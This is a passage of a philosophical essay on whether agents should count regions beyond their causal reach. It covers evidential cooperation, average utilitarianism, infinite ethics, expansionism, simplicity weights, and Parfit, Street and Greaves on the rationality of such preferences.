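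In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden finds this ratio hard to estimate. The case for compromise is much the same whatever someone values, which suggests that people with different values will respond to it alike. But a person's decision may be better evidence about people who closely resemble her, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. He guesses that his choices give him at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. At exactly 10 per cent, the musician should keep to her 10 units, and she should help the mathematicians only when they gain more than ten times what she loses.

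DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the argument should guide what humans do. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Gathering more evidence may not help, because some kinds of evidence would predictably lead agents to estimate very small correlations with others (Finnveden, *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*). The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on the idea, says in its *Overview* that the idea is not currently one of its research priorities.

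DiGiovanni's objection is weaker against the Wager, because the correlated agents there can all be altruists who want the same thing. If each of them takes only box B, each should expect to save more lives, and an altruist welcomes this wherever it happens. The Wager doesn't require agents with different values to compromise, so it would still hold if the agent's decision were correlated only with those of people who share her values, provided that there were enough of them and she cared about their patients.

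## Should an agent count only what lies within its causal reach?

Whether an average utilitarian should have a child can depend on beings beyond the event horizon, and such beings can give an evidential decision theorist a reason to compromise. Anyone who finds this absurd may want a rule that makes regions beyond the horizon irrelevant. Tarsney and Thomas discuss the causal domain restriction, which they take from Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011). Under this rule, an agent applies its values only to what might exist in its causal future, presumably its future light cone.

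Call that light cone F. Let V measure how good a world is, and let W(A) be the world that results from act A. An unrestricted agent picks the act with the highest V(W(A)). A restricted agent does the same, but deletes everything outside F from W(A) before applying V. This restriction applies to decisions, so someone can follow it and still believe that lives outside F are good or bad.

F contains everything the agent could affect, whether or not the act in question affects it. It includes part of the future of a galaxy 10 billion light years away, even if nobody from here ever goes there. F leaves out the whole past, including the ancient Egyptians. It also leaves out whatever is happening elsewhere at this moment, since not even light could get there in time.

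If an agent has an additive utility function, follows causal decision theory and maximises expected utility, counting only what lies within its causal reach changes none of its choices as long as the values are finite, because the value beyond its reach cancels when it compares options. The restriction does change the choices of average utilitarians. It also changes those of evidential agents, who would have to ignore what similar agents do beyond the horizon. For example, the musician who compromised with a distant mathematician would go back to producing only music.

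### Distant strangers and practicality

Halberstadt (2022), in *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, raised the Egyptology objection with aliens a billion light years away in place of the Egyptians. He thought it was a more serious problem for average utilitarianism than the better-known ones, because nobody could calculate, even in theory, whether to have a child. One commenter suggested averaging over one's own future light cone instead. Another argued that the average should include only what our possible actions could affect, since that is all we should care about.

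Halberstadt agreed that this would work but called it "a completely random definition of a utility function". The first commenter replied that the definition seemed closer to the intuitions that attract people to average utilitarianism. This is plausible, because someone who prefers a small, prosperous population to a large, poor one is probably thinking of people who will live together, without counting the Egyptians.

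But the restriction is less practical than it looks. A signal sent today would take a little over a billion years to reach Halberstadt's aliens. The agent can therefore leave those alive now out of the average, but it must still count any descendants alive when the signal arrives. It also still has to estimate the average welfare in some 20 billion galaxies. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who can reason about the far-future effects of an act should be able to reason about the happiness of aliens.

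Tarsney and Thomas also mention that people tend to care more about future events than about similar past ones, which would explain why it feels natural to leave out the Egyptians. Recent experiments appear to show that we do this for other people's lives as well as our own, contrary to what some philosophers have claimed. But philosophers have found the tendency very hard to justify, and it gives no reason to leave out a galaxy whose inhabitants have their whole future ahead of them.

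### Infinite worlds

Suppose the universe contains infinitely many inhabited planets, each worth at least 1 point, so that their total value is infinite. The total stays infinite whether an agent saves ten lives or kills a billion people, so an agent that ranks worlds by their totals must be indifferent between the two. Bostrom called this infinitarian paralysis and wrote that it "should count as a reductio by everyone's standards". Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that this problem threatens the case for giving priority to the far future, because even apparently vast effects could not make an infinite world better.

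If the universe holds infinite amounts of both good and bad, it may have no total value. In *On infinite ethics*, Joe Carlsmith considers a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. The sum depends on the order in which we count the same people. If we alternate between +2 and −1, it grows without limit. If we count three people at −1 after each one at +2, it falls without limit. If we count two, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0.

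The restriction helps if F contains only a finite amount of value. Given current science, it probably does, because the speed of light and entropy limit what we can cause, as Carlsmith says. In an accelerating universe, the speed of light limits how many galaxies we can reach, and entropy limits how long anyone can live in them. Both limits are needed to keep the value finite, since F extends endlessly into the future. If the acceleration ended, as it does in some recent models of dark energy, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear and F might contain infinitely many inhabited galaxies.

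Our influence might also turn out to be infinite for stranger reasons. Carlsmith suggests that people might one day learn to create new universes with infinite space-times, or discover that we live in a simulation run from a universe with fewer limits. If an agent thinks there is even one chance in 10³⁰ that F contains infinite value, then the expected value of F is infinite whatever it does. An act that doubled the chance would leave the expected value infinite. So the paralysis returns even when the agent counts only what lies inside its light cone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *on infinite ethics* complained that the essay had ignored his arguments that the value relevant to decisions is finite. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed the fact that the affectable universe is probably finite. But an agent that maximises expected value would still face the paralysis, because any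 remaining chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite.

Carlsmith also has a simpler remedy for cases where the world is infinite but an act's effects are finite. He would count the welfare that the act adds and ignore the total. If infinitely many people have welfare 1, raising ten of them to 2 adds 10 points. For an agent with additive values, this ranks such acts the same way the restriction does, without requiring the agent to disregard distant people. Both methods fail when an act's effects are infinite. Infinity therefore gives an agent with additive values little reason to adopt the restriction.

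### How an agent comes to disagree with itself

The restriction does make a difference for average utilitarians, but their judgements change over time as the contents of F change. Suppose 1,000 people live at home at welfare 5, 1,000,000 live in the colony at welfare 9, and nobody else exists. The people at home can add another 1,000 people to the home population at welfare 7. At first they can still influence the colony, but later it passes out of reach and drops out of F.

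| Who counts | Average if nobody is added | Average if 1,000 are added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and colony | 8.996 | 8.994 | Decline |
| Home only | 5 | 6 | Accept |

The home agent declines while it counts the colony and accepts once it stops. In the meantime, nothing has happened to the colonists, and the agent has learned nothing new about them or the 1,000 possible people.

The change of mind can lead the agent to destroy useful resources. While the colony still counts, the agent can foresee that it will later agree to add the new people, and it will accept a loss to prevent this. Suppose it can destroy the resources that the new people would need, which would lower everyone at home from 5 to 4. The average over home and colony would then be 8.995, which is better than the 8.994 it expects if its later self adds them. So it destroys the resources, and its later self is left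 with an average of 4 at home. Both selves would have preferred to keep the resources and add nobody, which would have given an average of 8.996 over home and colony and 5 at home.

Agents in different places can conflict too. Suppose an empty galaxy lies halfway between home and the colony, and both can still send ships there, although neither can reach the other. People at home want to settle 1,000 people there at welfare 7, because this would raise the average in their light cone from 5 to 6. The colonists want to stop them, because the settlement would lower the average in the colony's light cone from 9 to about 8.998. Both sides know the same facts and accept the same theory, but each has a reason to reach the galaxy first.

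Tarsney and Thomas give a smaller example and credit its argument essentially to Rabinowicz. Agent A can create either one person at welfare 0, who will live during a first period, or one person at welfare −1, who will live during a second. At the start of the second period, agent B will create either three people at welfare 5 or one person at welfare 6. Each agent wants the highest average welfare in its own causal future, so B ignores anyone who lived only in the first period.

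| A's choice | B's reply | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 0, first period | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Person at −1, second period | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Person at 0, first period | Three people at 5 (B won't choose this) | 3.75 | 5 |

A creates the person at −1, because one unhappy person in B's light cone makes B prefer the larger group. But A and B would both have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5. Tarsney and Thomas conclude more generally that earlier agents have an incentive to delay important events so that later agents will have to count them.

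A single agent might avoid the problem through resolute choice, adopting a plan and sticking to it even when a fresh assessment would favour something else. A resolute agent at home would keep declining after the colony had gone. But it would then be giving weight to people it can no longer affect, as if it had dropped the restriction. Resolute choice also doesn't help if the people at home and the colonists never agreed on a plan.

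Additive values avoid both conflicts. For a total utilitarian, the 1,000 new people add 7,000 points both before and after the colony passes out of reach, and settling the empty galaxy adds 7,000 whether someone at home or a colonist does the calculation. More generally, two agents with the same additive values and the same beliefs will agree about any act that either could encourage or prevent, because if one agent can influence what another does, everything the other's act affects is also in the first agent's causal future. So the restriction is consistent for agents with additive values, whose choices it doesn't change, but it creates conflicts for the average utilitarians who wanted it.

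### Does the restriction give up too much?

Tarsney and Thomas also object that the restriction gives up one of consequentialism's main attractions, that it asks us to improve the whole world without favouring any part of it. They find it much harder to see why anyone should want to improve her own future light cone while making the world as a whole worse.

A defender could point out that when the people at home add 1,000 others, nobody is worse off and the world gets worse only by having a lower average. But an average utilitarian can't dismiss this as mere arithmetic, because she holds that a higher average is what makes a world better. If she thinks people out of reach shouldn't affect whether adding a life is good, she would do better to adopt an additive theory, which implies this without restricting whom it counts.

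Their remaining objection is that the restriction may not remove the strangers' influence. Whatever most of us choose, a great many animals will live inside our future light cone. Tarsney and Thomas suggest perhaps 10¹³ mammals and 10¹⁶ vertebrates over the next century. Our choices may alter which animals are born but will hardly change how many live at each level of welfare. Similarly, choosing whether to spend $1 million on bed nets against malaria or on reducing the risk of human extinction will hardly change the welfare of most people alive today.

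In the earlier choice between helping 10 billion people and creating 100 billion more, a background of about 4.3 billion beings with an average welfare of zero was enough to make an average utilitarian create the new people. The mammals of the next hundred years number more than two thousand times that. If their average welfare is close to zero, an average utilitarian who ignored the past and every unreachable galaxy would still choose much as a critical-level utilitarian would.

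### Reach and observation

A stricter rule would count only what the agent, or later generations at home, could observe. People may confuse the two rules because both exclude galaxies already beyond the horizon, but only the stricter one excludes the colony.

| Place | In the causal future? | Observable from home? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Egypt | No | Partly, through what it left behind |
| A galaxy already beyond the horizon, as it is today | No | No |
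| The colony, when the ship is about to leave | Yes | No |
| Home next year | Yes | Yes |

In the launch case, the causal domain restriction counts the colony, so an additive agent gets 13 points for launching and 10 for staying, and it launches. The observation rule excludes the colony, which reduces the score for launching to 7, so the same agent stays. The observation rule can change even an additive agent's choices because it excludes parts of the universe that those choices affect.

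If a civilisation's ships travel at nearly light speed, the observation rule excludes about seven eighths of the volume the civilisation could ever reach. Under this rule, people at home could own a mine in that outer region that ran on the labour of suffering workers, and count none of the suffering as long as the mine shipped its metal only to other places in the region. The argument that we should care only about what we can affect does not support ignoring that suffering, since the owners could close the mine.

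### Expanding spheres

An agent that wants to handle infinite worlds could instead keep every region and decide how to add them up. The most popular approach of this kind is expansionism, which compares two worlds inside a growing sphere. In the words of *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, the better worlds are those whose totals "overtake the alternative worlds and remain in the lead forevermore". Carlsmith describes a version that Vallentyne and Kagan published in 1997 and mentions similar work by Hayden Wilkinson. Put simply, the procedure is this:

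1. Choose any point in space-time and draw a sphere around it.
2. Let D(r) be the total value of the first world inside radius r, minus that of the second.
3. The first world is better if there is some positive number k such that D(r) eventually stays above k, wherever the sphere started.

By this method, saving ten lives in an infinite universe is an improvement. Once the sphere is large enough to include the ten people, the world in which they survive has the higher total, however much further the sphere grows. A person a trillion light years away counts as much as a neighbour once the sphere reaches her. But a place that an act leaves unchanged adds the same amount to both worlds, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Arntzenius extended the method to uncertain outcomes by using the expected value at each location. If every planet in an endless row has an even chance of being worth 3 or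 nothing, each one counts as 1.5.

Comparing worlds by the total value inside an expanding sphere makes location matter. Carlsmith imagines an infinite line of utopian planets that never interact, and asks what it would be worth to pull them slightly closer together. Suppose they are 100 light years apart, each is worth 1 point, and we can reduce the gaps to 99 light years. Within a sphere of radius r light years, this adds about r/4,950 points. If the move also creates ten planets of misery, each worth −1,000, the rearranged world still has the higher total at every radius beyond about 50 million light years. By the same reasoning, any finite number of miserable planets would be worth accepting, although the inhabitants of the utopias would never notice the move.

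In another of his examples, from Amanda Askell, expansionism ranks a world of islands where three people in four are happy above one where three in four are sad. But both worlds contain the same people, and the second is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none.

A world where every second person in an endless line is happy seems better than one where only every fourth person in the same line is, because infinitely many people gain and nobody loses. Yet we can pair off the happy people in the two worlds one to one, and the unhappy people too. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the worlds are equally good. So anyone who thinks the first world is better has to count something other than welfare levels, such as who people are or where they live. Expansionists choose location because space-time, unlike a list of people, has a natural order.

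Expansionism also leaves many worlds unranked. Compare an endless row of empty planets with a row in which every planet to the left of a certain point is worth −1, the planet at that point is worth 100 and every planet to the right is worth 1. A sphere centred on the special planet always totals 100. A sphere centred d planets to its left totals 100 − 2d once it is large enough to include the special planet, and this is negative if d is more than 50. The comparison depends on where the sphere is centred, so expansionism ranks neither row as better.

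A more serious problem is that expansionism needs a way to match the locations in one world with those in the other, and there may be no sensible way to do this if the worlds have different numbers of dimensions. Carlsmith considers a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of an infinite world filled with happy people and a 1 per cent chance of an infinite world filled with mildly unhappy people, where the two worlds' locations can't be matched. This lottery looks better than one with the welfare levels swapped, but expansionism can't rank the two. He still says expansionism is probably his current favourite among the theories he surveys.

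### Simplicity weights

Another approach multiplies the value of each place by a weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Advocates often give more weight to places with shorter descriptions. The idea comes from UDASSA, a theory that uses the same weights to set the probability someone should assign to being a particular observer in an infinite world.

Carlsmith illustrates it with an infinite row of numbered rooms. The weights he suggests fall too slowly to have a finite sum, but steeper ones work. If a room's number has n binary digits, let its weight be 1/2²ⁿ⁻¹. (A description has to signal where it ends, which roughly doubles its length.)

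| Rooms | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8 to 15 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

If everyone in the row has welfare 1, the weighted total is 1, and raising everyone's welfare to 2 doubles it. An agent can compare these worlds and calculate expected values. But the total can still be infinite if welfare grows as fast as the weights shrink. One reply is that a single moment of experience can hold only so much pleasure or pain, but Carlsmith thinks this avoids the problem rather than solving it.

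The weights also have alarming implications for people in high-numbered rooms. If the people in rooms 1 to 3 have welfare 1 and everyone from room 4 onwards has −1, the weighted total is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so three happy people outweigh infinitely many miserable ones. And if only three people exist, all happy and in rooms 100 to 102, moving them to rooms 1 to 3 multiplies the value of the world by 2,048 without making any of them happier. Expansionism avoids this last fault, because under it such moves don't change the world's value when only finitely many people exist.

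These weights don't depend directly on distance from the agent. Picking out one galaxy from the 20 billion within reach takes about 34 binary digits, whether it is the Milky Way or the colony's galaxy, unless one of them has a feature that makes it easy to describe. With a richer way of describing places, a very remote room with a round number can also count for more than its neighbours. So simplicity weights are not a milder version of the causal domain restriction. They avoid its inconsistency over time, because the colony's weight stays the same when it passes out of reach.

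An agent can also apply simplicity weights to whole universes, which weakens any discount it places on the future. Suppose it halves the value of each successive century, counting from the start of a universe. The millionth century of our universe is also the first century of another possible universe, one that begins in the state ours will have reached by then. To describe that universe, the agent needs only a description of ours plus a date. In the code used for the rooms, the date takes 39 binary digits, so the century's value is halved 39 times instead of about a million.

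Much of this depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Describing a place may take 20 more bits in one language than in another, which makes its weight about a million times smaller. When people use simplicity to form beliefs, they can hope that evidence will eventually outweigh the choice of language, but no evidence could do this for weights that measure how much a place matters.

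Matolcsi, in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, gives up the search for a formal rule because he thinks agents could exploit any such rule. Under simplicity weights, a civilisation could make itself count for more by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, since "the people around the largest obelisk" is a short description. Rival civilisations would then have reason to build larger ones. He also suspects that simplicity appeals to us only because we have seen that our world obeys simple laws. He finds it about as compelling to weight worlds by how dramatic they are.

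He proposes instead that each person divide her concern among several ways of weighting worlds and moments, with a limit on how much each weighting can contribute. He gives only about 0.1 per cent of his own concern to mathematical simplicity. But because the world around him looks so lawlike, he estimates that simple worlds account for about 99 per cent of his influence. He admits that his numbers are "kind of made up". In practice, he would act much like someone who weights worlds by simplicity.

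The limits prevent infinite totals, but they also make choices depend on unreachable places again. Suppose someone gives 2 per cent of her concern to the whole of space and 2 per cent to our galaxy, and each region contributes value in proportion to how much of it is full of happy lives. A colony that would fill a thousandth of space is worth 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to her. If launching it uses up a two-thousandth of what our galaxy could hold, she loses 0.00001, so she launches. Now suppose that, before the launch, astronomers discover that space contains a hundred times as many stars as they thought, with all the extra ones out of reach. The colony would then fill only a hundred-thousandth of space and be worth 0.0000002, which is less than the loss to our galaxy, so she doesn't launch.

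## Is indifference to such regions an error or one preference among others?

Indifference to regions that are empty or out of reach is a preference that some agents have and others lack, unless one of two claims is true. The first is that nobody can coherently value such regions, which would make indifference the only sensible attitude. The second is that everybody must value them, or at least the inhabited ones, which would make indifference an error. If both claims are false, someone who divides her concern between our galaxy and the whole of space can choose the shares herself, and can give distant space nothing.

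### Where value comes from and where it lies

Even if things matter only because someone cares about them, a galaxy with nobody in it could still matter, because whoever cares about it can be elsewhere, just as a house's owner doesn't have to be in the house. People who think that nobody can coherently value an empty region often start from the idea that value comes from valuers, but to conclude from this that an empty region can't matter is to confuse where value comes from with where it lies.

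J. Baird Callicott, who retold Routley's case of the last people, drew this distinction in environmental ethics in the 1980s. He held that all value comes from conscious beings, but that what they value need not be conscious or a state of anyone's consciousness. Robert Elliot made a similar argument in 1985. Someone who thinks all value depends on attitudes can still value a forest for its own features rather than for what it does for her.

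Suppose an astronomer wants a galaxy to keep its spiral arms, even though nobody will ever visit it. The preference would not exist without her, but it is about the galaxy, not her own satisfaction. Similarly, a reader can prefer one of Moore's two unseen worlds without being in either.

Mannison's claim that a world without valuers has no values is therefore ambiguous. If he meant that nobody in such a world values anything, he was right, but people elsewhere can still prefer that world to another. If he meant that people elsewhere can't sensibly have such a preference, he needed a further argument. If the astronomer can protect the galaxy by acting today, she doesn't first have to decide whether it stops having value when the last being who cares about it dies, because she has the preference when she acts.

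Decision theory treats it as ordinary for an agent to have preferences about outcomes it will never experience. Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, imagines creatures so short-lived that they never experience the results of any decision, like people deciding on their deathbeds. These creatures can still prefer some futures to others and maximise expected utility. Price thinks an agent can care about anything as long as it is real, which would include a dead galaxy.

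So people can coherently value empty regions, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to start valuing them. If the spiral arms are valuable because of the astronomer's attitude, then someone who prefers scattered rubble can make rubble valuable in the same way.

### What the axioms of utility theory permit

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Modern textbooks usually give four:

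1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

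An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The converse is also true. Take any function that gives a number to each outcome, rank lotteries by its expected value, and the ranking will satisfy all four axioms. So let h be the value at home, s the value in the supercluster, and

U = h + w·s,

where w can be any number. In the launch case, staying at home is worth 10 points and launching is worth 7 + 6w.

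| Weight w | Launching | Staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | Launch |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0 | 7 | 10 | Stay |
| −1 | 1 | 10 | Stay |

An agent that gives the colonists' happiness a weight of −1 thinks it bad for them to be happy. Most people would find this repellent, but it violates none of the axioms. Likewise, no one can lead an agent with a weight of zero through a circle of trades that leaves it where it started but poorer. This agent would let the colonists suffer horribly to gain a hundredth of a point at home, and the outcome would be better by its own standards.

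The axiom of completeness helps distinguish indifference from having no settled view. Suppose someone says she doesn't care whether the supercluster holds a paradise or a hell. If she gives it zero weight, she must prefer the hell plus a penny to the paradise. If she turns the penny down, she wasn't indifferent, and if she can't decide, her preferences may be incomplete. Many people who say they don't care about the far side of the universe would probably hesitate over the penny.

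### The point of view of the universe

The axioms permit a weight of zero, so the claim that everyone must value distant regions needs a further principle. Sidgwick offered one in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than any other's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. He inferred that a rational being should aim at good in general, as far as his efforts can achieve it, not just at one part of it.

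By this principle, indifference to the colonists is a mistake, because their good is attainable and a rational agent must count it equally with the good of people at home. People beyond the event horizon matter just as much, but an agent that considers only what its acts cause can do nothing for them. Sidgwick thought that nothing was good apart from some relation to consciousness, so on his view a galaxy that stays dead gives the agent nothing to aim at, and indifference to it is not a mistake.

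It is less clear why an agent must adopt the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick argued that if an egoist claims his own happiness is good from that point of view, one can reply that other people's happiness is equally good from there. But Sidgwick found no argument that would persuade an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Someone who says only that she cares about what happens in her own part of the universe could resist in the same way.

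### Future Tuesdays and the one-mile limit

Parfit tried to show that a preference can be irrational even when it involves no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, that he will mind it when it comes, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Parfit considered this irrational because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

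Another of Parfit's characters, the within-a-mile altruist, cares greatly about people who suffer less than a mile away but hardly at all about anyone farther off. Parfit allowed that people might reasonably care more about their own community, but he objected to the arbitrary line, because a few extra yards are no reason to ignore someone in agony just over a mile away.

An altruist who cared only about people within the event horizon would be like Parfit's altruist, but with a limit of 16.5 billion light years instead of one mile. She could say that her limit isn't arbitrary because her influence ends there, whereas Parfit's altruist could easily help somebody two miles away. That is a good reason not to spend effort on people beyond the limit, but it doesn't explain why their suffering should be less bad. It also doesn't support indifference to the colony, which is within reach.

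To exclude the colony, she would have to count only places from which a traveller could still report home. By Ord's figures, that limit is now about 8.2 billion light years. If two groups of settlers had equally good lives on opposite sides of it, only one group would count. This closely resembles Parfit's one-mile line, since the places on either side differ only in whether people at home could ever hear from them.

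### Could the indifferent person be making no mistake?

Philosophers who follow David Hume reply that reason cannot criticise a preference in this way. Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought a preference could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief about what exists or how to achieve something. On this view, we can correct someone who ignores the colony because she thinks the ship vanishes, but not someone who accepts that the ship arrives and still doesn't care.

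Sharon Street developed a position of this kind in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She holds that what matters for an agent ultimately depends on the values the agent starts from. If Parfit's man were perfectly coherent and did not care about future Tuesdays, he would have good reason to choose the agony. Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. We can find their values bizarre, and try to stop them from acting on those values, without supposing that they have overlooked some fact about what matters.

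Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, may not be coherent enough to support Street's point. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes a reading she had considered, in which his preferences change at midnight as Tuesday begins and he then regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. As Street observed, this effectively puts his earlier and later selves in conflict. The conflict would disappear if he remained indifferent throughout Tuesday, but it is hard to see how he could be in agony and not mind it at all.

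A person who is indifferent to the colony is a better example of a coherent eccentric than the man in Parfit's case. That case is persuasive largely because the man who chooses the agony will also suffer it. She never becomes a colonist, so she never lives through what she ignored, and no later self needs to regret her choice. Her indifference may be morally worse than his, because other people suffer the consequences.

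If, as the Humean reply holds, no coherent preference is mistaken, then caring about distant people isn't mistaken either, and neither is wanting them to suffer. So a person who gives the colony no weight can use this reply to defend her own preference, but not to argue that people who want to launch the ship are mistaken.

### Nobody there, or not here

People may give a region no weight for two very different reasons, its content or its position. One person may be indifferent to a region because it holds nobody whose life could go well or badly. Another may be indifferent to a region full of people because it is far away, out of sight or in another universe.

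An agent indifferent only to regions without observers could still apply its utility function to everything that exists. It would count people wherever they are and value lifeless matter only for their sake, as with the soil that grows their food. It would launch the ship and be sorry to learn of suffering beyond the event horizon, but it would not care whether a galaxy that stayed lifeless was beautiful or ugly.

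A commenter on *Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, an essay about many-worlds theories, has the second kind. He treats "real" as a word like "here", whose meaning depends on who uses it. He says he cares only about things that are real to him, meaning things linked to him by a chain of causal connections, however long. This limit is much wider than a light cone. It includes the colony, which the ship connects to Earth, and a galaxy beyond the event horizon, which is connected to us by the light it sent long ago. It excludes only wholly separate universes. If the inhabitants of such a universe followed the same rule, they would care about their own universe and ignore ours.

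We can compare the two kinds of indifference by imagining that the agent moves to the colony. An agent that counts persons anywhere would still rank whole worlds the same way, while an agent that counts only what is around it would reverse its priorities. This difference also affects what the agents want to know. Suppose each wakes up in a windowless room, with a 70 per cent chance that the room is at home and a 30 per cent chance that it is in the colony. Each can press either a button that gives people at home 5 points or one that gives the colonists 8.

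| | Counts persons anywhere | Counts only people around it |
|---|---|---|
| Home button, location unknown | 5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Colony button, location unknown | 8 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |
| Best choice after learning the location | 8 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9 |

The agent that counts only people around it would give up as many as 2.4 points to find out where it was, while the other would give up nothing. This is coherent, just as a mother might pay to learn which of two children was hers before deciding which to help. But she could explain her preference by her relationship with the child, whereas the agent in the room may not have met anyone in either place.

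Preferences that depend on position can therefore survive a change of place when they express a tie, such as love, a promise or a shared life. If the person at home ignores the colonists because she feels no tie to them, her attitude is consistent, but it also excludes strangers on her own planet. If she cares about strangers at home but ignores identical strangers in the colony, she needs to explain the difference, and distance alone is no better a reason than the altruist's one-mile line.

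It is also unclear how near something must be for an agent that cares only about what is near to care about it. *The Politics of the Self* imagines creatures called Anchorites, who are indifferent to one another, and then Super-Anchorites, who at each moment care only about what they do and what happens to them at that moment. Few people would accept this as a way to live. But someone who defends indifference to the colony merely by saying that the colonists are elsewhere would have to explain why she should care about next year, which is also not here and now.

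Among humans, acquaintance often weakens this kind of indifference. A person who reads a detailed account of life in a distant city may start to care about the people there, and she would probably feel the same about the colonists if she could know them. Learning more about a galaxy that will stay dead is less likely to make her care about it, unless she comes to value its beauty. This is some evidence that indifference by content would survive reflection better. However, it is evidence about human psychology, and someone with unusual but coherent preferences could know everything about the colonists and still not care about them.

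Indifference to a region because it seems to hold no observers depends on a factual belief that could be false. An agent that strip-mines a planet inhabited by insects may do great harm by its own standards if the insects have experiences.

Some of the usual incentives to consider other people's interests are missing when those people can never reply. Neighbours who ignore each other's interests may learn that they both do better if they cooperate. Colonists who are out of reach can offer people at home nothing in return, so a person who cares only about home loses nothing there by ignoring them. Correlated decisions might restore some incentive to cooperate, but only for agents that use evidential reasoning and have something to gain in the places they do care about.

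### Probability as a degree of concern

So far the dispute has taken for granted that what exists is a matter of fact and that only the caring could be up to the agent. A more radical view treats some of what we call belief as a kind of caring too. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, considers in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* what the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds could mean:

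1. One world is real, and the weights express the agent's beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights express beliefs about which one the agent is in.
3. Possible worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai mainly objects that the weights seem arbitrary on every reading. Before an agent has observed anything, the weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of them contains some information. Simplicity weights, for example, depend on the choice of programming language. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people can have arbitrary values, while arbitrary beliefs look like a mistake, but grants that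 this may only add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

An agent's probabilities for different worlds can be read as measures of how much it cares about each one, because decision theory multiplies each probability by a utility, and only the product affects what the agent does. Suppose one bet pays 10 points in world A and another pays 30 in world B. Someone who cares equally about the two worlds, but thinks A is three times as likely to be the real one, values both bets at 7.5 points. Someone else, who thinks both worlds are real but cares three times as much about A, also values both bets at 7.5 if her weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The two will make the same choice between any other pair of bets on these worlds, so nobody could tell from their choices whose weights were probabilities and whose were degrees of caring.

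Someone who is indifferent to another universe gives it no weight, so she makes the same choices as someone who is certain that it doesn't exist. In the colony ship case, denying that the ship arrived was a factual error, but not caring about it wasn't. On the fourth reading, this difference disappears when the agents are weighing whole universes. Neither has made an error, because the weights are not claims about what exists.

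An even more radical view denies that there is any fact about which possible worlds exist. On this view, we plan for a world with simple laws only because we care more about such worlds. A finite mind can't consider every possible world, so its concern will have limits, but they come from the mind rather than from reality. The weight we give each world is therefore entirely contingent. The view doesn't have to explain why reality would favour simple worlds, but it also doesn't explain why we favour them.

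### Caring about quantum branches

In the many-worlds interpretation, physics provides a candidate for how much to care about each branch. Quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement, and the Born rule says that the probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude. But if every result occurs in some branch, it is unclear what this could be the probability of. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed that an agent should care about all of its future branches in proportion to their Born weights, which make up a caring measure.

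In her example, an agent that hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a measurement with two possible results, up and down. If the agent signs, its successor in the up branch has to eat olives and its successor in the down branch gets chocolate. If it doesn't sign, nobody gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 point and olives −1, and the down branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the agent signs. It knows that one successor will get each result, and it signs because it cares more about the successor who gets chocolate.

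One alternative is to care equally about every branch. Greaves rejects this because physics doesn't define how many branches there are. Dividing up the world slightly differently can greatly change the number of branches with a given result without changing their total weight. She also finds it very hard to devise any other systematic rule that doesn't depend on such arbitrary details.

Greaves grants that someone could consistently refuse to care about weight. Such people would tend to die out in the high-weight branches, but that wouldn't matter to them. She compares them with someone who consistently has no concern for his own future. She thinks his consistency doesn't undermine the claim that rational people look after their interests. She also notes that decision theory already demands more than consistency in how agents treat chances, though it allows them tastes most people would find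 bizarre. So for Greaves, how much someone cares about each branch is not simply a matter of taste.

Price thinks that the Born rule, as a guide to decisions in many-worlds quantum mechanics, is "mere preference". A rule for weighting branches is also a rule for choosing between complete futures that contain many branches, and an agent may already have preferences about those futures. He argues that an agent can use reason to work out how to act on its preferences, but not to decide which ones to have.

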